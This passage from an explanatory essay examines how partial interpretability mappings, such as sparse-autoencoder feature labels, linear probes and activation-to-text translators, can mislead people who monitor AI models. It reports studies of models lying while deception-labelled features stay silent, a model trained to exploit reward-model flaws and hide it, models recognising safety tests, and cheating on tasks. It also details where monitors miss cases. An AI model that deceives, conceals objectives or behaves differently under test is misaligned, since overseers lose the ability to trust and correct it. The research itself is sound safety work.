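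Four leading grandmasters took part. They tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied the moves that AlphaZero preferred, and then tried positions they had not seen. Their scores were:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | +42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | +25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | +17 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | +6 |

All four improved without being given a name or definition for any of the concepts. They learned from examples, as children learn most words. But each score is based on so few positions that the smallest gain was one extra correct answer. The study had no control group, so part of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. It also can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the teachability filter removed those that even another copy of AlphaZero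 failed to learn.

It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concept or formed one of their own that picks out the same moves in these positions. This is Quine's problem again, and testing more positions could narrow the possibilities but not settle the question. The difference hardly matters to a chess player as long as the moves are good.

### Prediction, local translation and learning

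These cases suggest that people can still do three things without a shared conceptualization, and each has a different weakness.

People who don't share a model's concepts can still predict its behaviour. A spectator who knows AlphaZero's record can predict that it will beat a grandmaster without understanding any of its moves. This kind of prediction needs no mapping, but it relies on the future resembling the past. The theorem from Friedl and colleagues shows exactly where that fails, because the honest agent and the evaluation simulator have identical records up to the first question the evaluator gets wrong.

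They can also translate locally. The rule for yinda works for pools with a record of when they hold water, and it would still work if every other landscape term in the two languages were untranslatable. A reporter might likewise answer one question about one diamond without a complete alignment between the predictor and its users. Local translations need a third thing to compare both sides with, such as the landscape or a set of inputs. They also don't combine well. A rule for pools and a rule for hills aren't connected, so a program can't use them to detect a contradiction as LogMap does with axioms.

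People can also learn the new concept, as the grandmasters may have done. Of the three options, only this one extends what a person can think about, but it is slow. Even at one hour per feature, learning a dictionary of a million features would take about 500 years of full-time work. People would have to pick the few concepts worth learning before they understood them.

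## Where do partial mappings mislead people who oversee models?

An overseer is a person or team that relies on information about a model to decide whether to trust, correct or stop it. Overseers can't spend 500 years learning a feature dictionary, so they have to work with the labels that exist. Suppose a dictionary has a feature labelled "deception", and an overseer monitors that feature while the model works for customers. The label is a partial mapping, so it may leave out some kinds of deception, cover things that aren't deception, or be accurate only on some inputs. How much harm this does depends on what the overseer infers from the label.

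### "The feature is silent, so the behaviour is absent"

Suppose the overseer has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive. The feature is active on 60 of those and on 40 honest ones:

| | Feature active | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Honest | 40 | 9,860 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 100 transcripts with an active feature are well worth reading, since 60% of them are deceptive. The transcripts where the feature is inactive still include 40 deceptive ones, or 0.4%, compared with 1% of the whole collection. So the risk is lower when the feature is inactive, by a bit more than half. It is easy to overestimate this reduction on seeing that 99.6% of those transcripts are honest, because 99% of the whole collection is honest too.

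When the behaviour is rare and false alarms are few, a simple approximation holds:

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{silent}) \approx \text{base rate} \times (1 - \text{recall})$$

To make silence cut the risk tenfold, the feature would need a recall of about 0.9.

Now suppose that a new kind of deception replaces the old one, and the feature is active on only 10 of the 100 deceptive transcripts. The number of transcripts without an alert grows to 9,950, and 90 of them (0.9%) are deceptive. That is close to the 1% rate among all transcripts, so the overseer learns almost nothing from the absence of an alert. The number of alerts has also halved, from 100 to 50, and an overseer who doesn't know the true number of deceptive transcripts could easily mistake this for an improvement in the model.

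Monitoring a second feature helps only if it catches deceptive transcripts that the first one misses. If each feature misses 40 of 100 deceptive transcripts and the misses are independent, only about 16 will get past both. If both features miss the same 40, the second catches nothing new.

Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate" misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". In the example, how little we learn from a failure depends on the recall, which is usually unknown for rare and varied behaviour.

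Features labelled as related to deception can be inactive while a model lies. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game in which players hide which side they are on. They told each model that it was the secret leader of one faction and that the other players were demanding to know its allegiance. All 38 models lied at least once. They then examined labelled features in a Gemma model as it told such lies. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the examples. Only one labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active.

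DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and some of the models played only two rounds. The result is also harder to interpret because the models were playing a game. A model might represent a bluff as a move rather than a betrayal, just as people don't usually call a poker player who bluffs a liar. The labels could then be accurate but useless to an overseer who wanted to catch every false statement.

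### "The named features are the whole story"

An SAE's features reconstruct only part of each activation, and Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

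Newer methods also leave a lot out. The system that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built to translate activations into text leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

These percentages don't show which information is missing. Suppose only 0.5% of the variance in a model's activations lies along the direction that distinguishes deceptive text from honest text. A reconstruction that lost this direction completely, and nothing else, would still explain 99.5% of the variance. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

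The error is also partly systematic. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. So if an overseer's SAE does badly on some kind of text, switching to a larger one may not fix the problem.

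A partial mapping can lack concepts that the model clearly has. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but they could find features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. They could detect this gap by checking against a known list of boroughs, but overseers have no complete list of the ways a model might deceive, so they could miss a similar gap there.

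The features an SAE finds may also lack usable labels, and averages can hide this. Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that researchers usually average label scores over the whole dictionary, although some features are active far more often than others, and the very frequent ones often seem uninterpretable. For example, a dictionary of 100,000 features could have good labels for all but 100 of them, or 99.9% of the total. If 50 features are active on a typical word and 30 of them are among those 100, then 60% of the features active on that word lack a good label. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it is active.

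### "The label means what I mean by it"

An overseer who searches a feature dictionary for "deception" may treat every feature with a related label as a general deception detector. Some of the labels in the party-game study were plainly narrower than that. There is no reason to expect a feature for falsehoods in political speech to respond when a player denies being the secret leader.

Other features are broader than an overseer would expect. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for backdoors in computer code, which are hidden ways into a system. The feature was also active on pictures of devices with hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. An overseer might want a feature this broad, but someone who counted its activations to estimate how often a model writes backdoors would also count conversations about spy gadgets.

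A feature can also track the subject of a conversation instead of the behaviour. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave Llama models 149 prompts in which the model could trade illegally on inside information. Average feature activations clearly separated the cases where the model made the trade from those where it refused. The features that differed most had labels about quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. DeLeeuw and colleagues see signs of ethical decision-making in this pattern. A simpler explanation is that placing an order involves quantities and trading code, while refusing one doesn't. If so, the same features would also separate legal trades from refusals, and an overseer who used them to detect insider trading would flag legal trades too.

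Changing the features' strengths gave another reason to doubt the labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 features with deception-related labels while Llama 3.3 70B played a version of the party game. The model kept lying when they turned these features up and when they turned them down as far as the tool allowed. Turning down features about bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool worked at least for simple topics. Either the labels are wrong or the lying depends on many features at once.

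A partial mapping can mislead overseers when the human word has two meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Text translations of its activations referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. A plan to mislead the user should have produced such references earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering a discrepancy, and a separate analysis of its features supported this. The model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and its answer drew more strongly on that result than on the tool's. "Deception" can mean an intention to mislead or just the presence of something false, and an overseer would respond very differently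 to each.

### "It worked on the test data"

In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested whether SAE features could detect harmful intent in what users ask a chatbot. They compared the features with a *linear probe*, which is about the simplest alternative. A probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation,

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b,$$

with weights learned from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless.

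They trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts to the model Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests came with text meant to get round the model's refusals. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding sentence. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other collections, which included unfamiliar attempts to get round refusals and unfamiliar harmless requests.

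Smith and colleagues expected the SAE to do better on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe can use every number in the activation, so it might pick up on accidental differences between the two groups of training prompts. A detector limited to a few clean concepts should have less opportunity to do that. The results went the other way:

| Detector | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
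|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | perfect | perfect | nearly perfect (0.999) |
| One SAE feature | poor fit | worse than the probe | worse than the probe, though the best came close in some cases |
| About 20 SAE features | good fit | nearly perfect | clearly worse than the probe |

The 0.999 is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

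Someone who tested the 20-feature detector only on prompts like those it learned from would have thought it excellent, and would have thought the SAE's reconstruction error mattered little. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score fell by only 0.0018 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A probe that scores 0.999 ranks about one pair in a thousand the wrong way round, and a fall of 0.048 raises that to about one in twenty.

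Other comparisons mostly agree. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found across many datasets that SAE probes don't consistently beat simple methods. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared SAE features with raw activations for detecting lies in Gemma 2 27B. The features generally scored the same or slightly lower, but they improved some of the scores on a set of tests that pressured the model to produce harmful content.

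It isn't clear why the features did worse. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some, or harmful intent may not be one of the model's basic concepts. A comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says the results fit the idea that "SAEs faithfully capture the model's ontology and not the things we want". In ontology alignment terms, the human class might match only a complicated expression built from many features, which a list of single features would not include. A probe avoids this problem because it starts from the human class and looks for a combination of numbers that fits it.

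This makes probes a better choice when an overseer already knows what to look for and has examples. Probes can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to train them on, and the main attraction of a dictionary is that it can. The comparison was also a little unfair to the SAE, because the probe benefited from data problems the SAE had exposed. In an early version of the data, one of the SAE features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones was for question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by detecting question marks. Smith and colleagues fixed this and other accidental differences before training the probe. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find such flaws with simpler methods.

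### Do explanations make people trust a model too much?

These inferences would do less damage if overseers were suspicious of labels, but experiments with earlier kinds of explanation suggest that people often aren't.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law-school entrance exam, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results. Adding explanations didn't improve the results further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

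In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Only some participants could see how the model calculated its prices. When the model had few inputs, those participants were better at predicting the prices it would give. But when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting it, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. The experiments had 3,800 participants in total, so this result is unlikely to be a fluke.

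Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from being misled. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about two common interpretability tools. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

Explanations can also reduce over-reliance when they make an AI's answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found this effect when people solved hard mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it.

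None of these studies used labelled features, so we can only guess how their results apply to such features. A bare label such as "deception" doesn't make checking easier. A label shown with the words that activated the feature and some examples where the label failed might have the same effect as the helpful explanations in the maze experiment.

### Finding a hidden objective

The best case for labelled features comes from work where people used them to form hypotheses and then checked these in some other way. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. The researchers had first trained the model on invented research papers about flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The papers listed 52 flaws, such as a preference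 for recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

The three teams that could inspect the model's internals and training data all found the objective, using tools that included SAE features. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

Later results make the features look less impressive. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount, Trenton Bricken and colleagues repeated the exercise with an AI agent as the auditor. The agent succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the invented papers, but failed with one trained without them. The first SAE may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search the training data. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE on general text only, it didn't reliably help their auditing agent. It had a feature for chocolate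 in recipes but none for exploiting a reward model, so the agent could detect one symptom but not the objective behind it.

Text translation did better. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an auditor that could read the translations but not the training data found the objective 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without the translations, even with other interpretability tools. This is a real advance, since the translator's own training text didn't include the invented papers either. But more than four in five audits still failed to identify the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the translations didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours found, and mainly helped auditors connect a behaviour they had already seen with the idea of exploiting a reward model. So if an audit of a new model found no hidden objective, the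 overseer would have learned very little about whether the model had one.

The result also depended on which layer the translator read. Translations of a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while translations of a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual quirks but not the objective that connected them.

### Monitors that turn activations into text

When testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic also used text translations to look for signs that the model represented a test as a test without saying so. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. Anthropic reports such signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding behaviour and on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on its website.

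Nobody can check these figures directly, because there is no independent record of what the model represented. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changes in the expected direction. It was higher on tests than in real use, it rose and fell when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a representation of being tested, and it tended to fall when they rewrote the tests to look more realistic. They don't claim that 26% is the right number. On one test, in which the model has a chance to blackmail an engineer, the translations showed less awareness of being tested than the model's written reasoning did. The researchers translated only 50 of the several thousand tokens in each response, and most of the 50 fell outside the short passage where the model mentioned the possibility of a test, so the translations may have missed awareness that was there.

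The translations also contain false statements. One says that a poem about a rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the translations of several neighbouring tokens. These findings come from claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. They may or may not hold for claims about what the model was doing with the text, which are the claims an overseer needs.

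The wording of a direct question can affect the answer. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether that model represents the conversation as a test. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a system of this kind, rewording the question shifted its scores by about ten percentage points. The question can also suggest an answer, so they give more weight to concepts that appear unprompted.

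Translating each activation takes about 500 tokens of text, so an overseer can't practically translate every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that needs less computation, the J++ lens, which uses a single linear map at each layer to read out words for the concepts a model represents there. It also filters out some spurious words that an earlier version produced. They present it as early work.

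Overseers are already using tools like these. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on methods for translating activations into text, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Overseers also use simpler probes. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind for detecting attempts to misuse a model, though not for detecting a model that pursues its own aims. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes for detecting when a model cheats on a task to earn its reward.

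One argument for using imperfect tools is that overseers have relied heavily on the reasoning models write out before they answer, and this reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) still describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. A monitor with a recall of 0.6 would miss 40% of the cases it should catch, so it would be useful alongside other checks but not in place of them.

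### What an overseer needs besides the label

Ontology alignment offers a simple improvement, which is to record how each feature relates to the human class instead of only naming it. The relation determines which inferences are safe:

| Relation of the feature to "deceptive" | If the feature is active | If the feature is silent |
|---|---|---|
| equivalent | deceptive | honest |
| narrower | deceptive | could be either |
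| broader | could be either | honest |
| overlapping | could be either | could be either |

Real features have exceptions, so "deceptive" here means "probably deceptive". The table shows that an overseer might want different features for different jobs. A narrow feature is good for flagging deception, while a broad one is better for deciding which transcripts nobody needs to read. The feature for secrecy in the party game might be broad, if it is also active on harmless secrets such as surprise parties.

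The overseer also needs to know the feature's recall and the kinds of text it was measured on. Measuring recall requires reading silent transcripts, and a lot of them when the behaviour is rare. In the example at the start, 0.4% of the silent transcripts were deceptive, so someone who read a random 500 of them would have a 13% chance of finding no deception at all. Finding none in 500 would only show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below about 0.6%. There could still be 59 deceptive transcripts among the 9,900, which would put the feature's recall as low as 0.5. A report that gave the recall as "0.5 or higher, on customer-service transcripts in English" would be much more useful to the overseer than a label.

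A monitor should also report coverage for the specific text being checked, rather than an average. An SAE's reconstruction error is easy to calculate for every token without labels or a judge model. Overseers can use it to see when the dictionary describes a passage badly, and the monitor can then report "no reading" instead of "nothing found". Similarly, SAE-IDF can leave a class unmatched when the two best candidates score almost the same.

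Suppose the monitor abstains on the 900 silent transcripts with the largest reconstruction errors, and people read those instead. If 30 of the 40 missed cases are among them, the remaining 9,000 silent transcripts contain only 10 deceptive ones, or 0.1%. But if the missed cases are spread evenly, the 900 will include only about four of them, and the rate in the rest will stay at 0.4%. Abstaining justifies the extra reading only if the monitor tends to fail where its reconstruction is poor. An overseer can test this by checking whether reconstruction errors are unusually large on deceptive transcripts that the feature is known to have missed.
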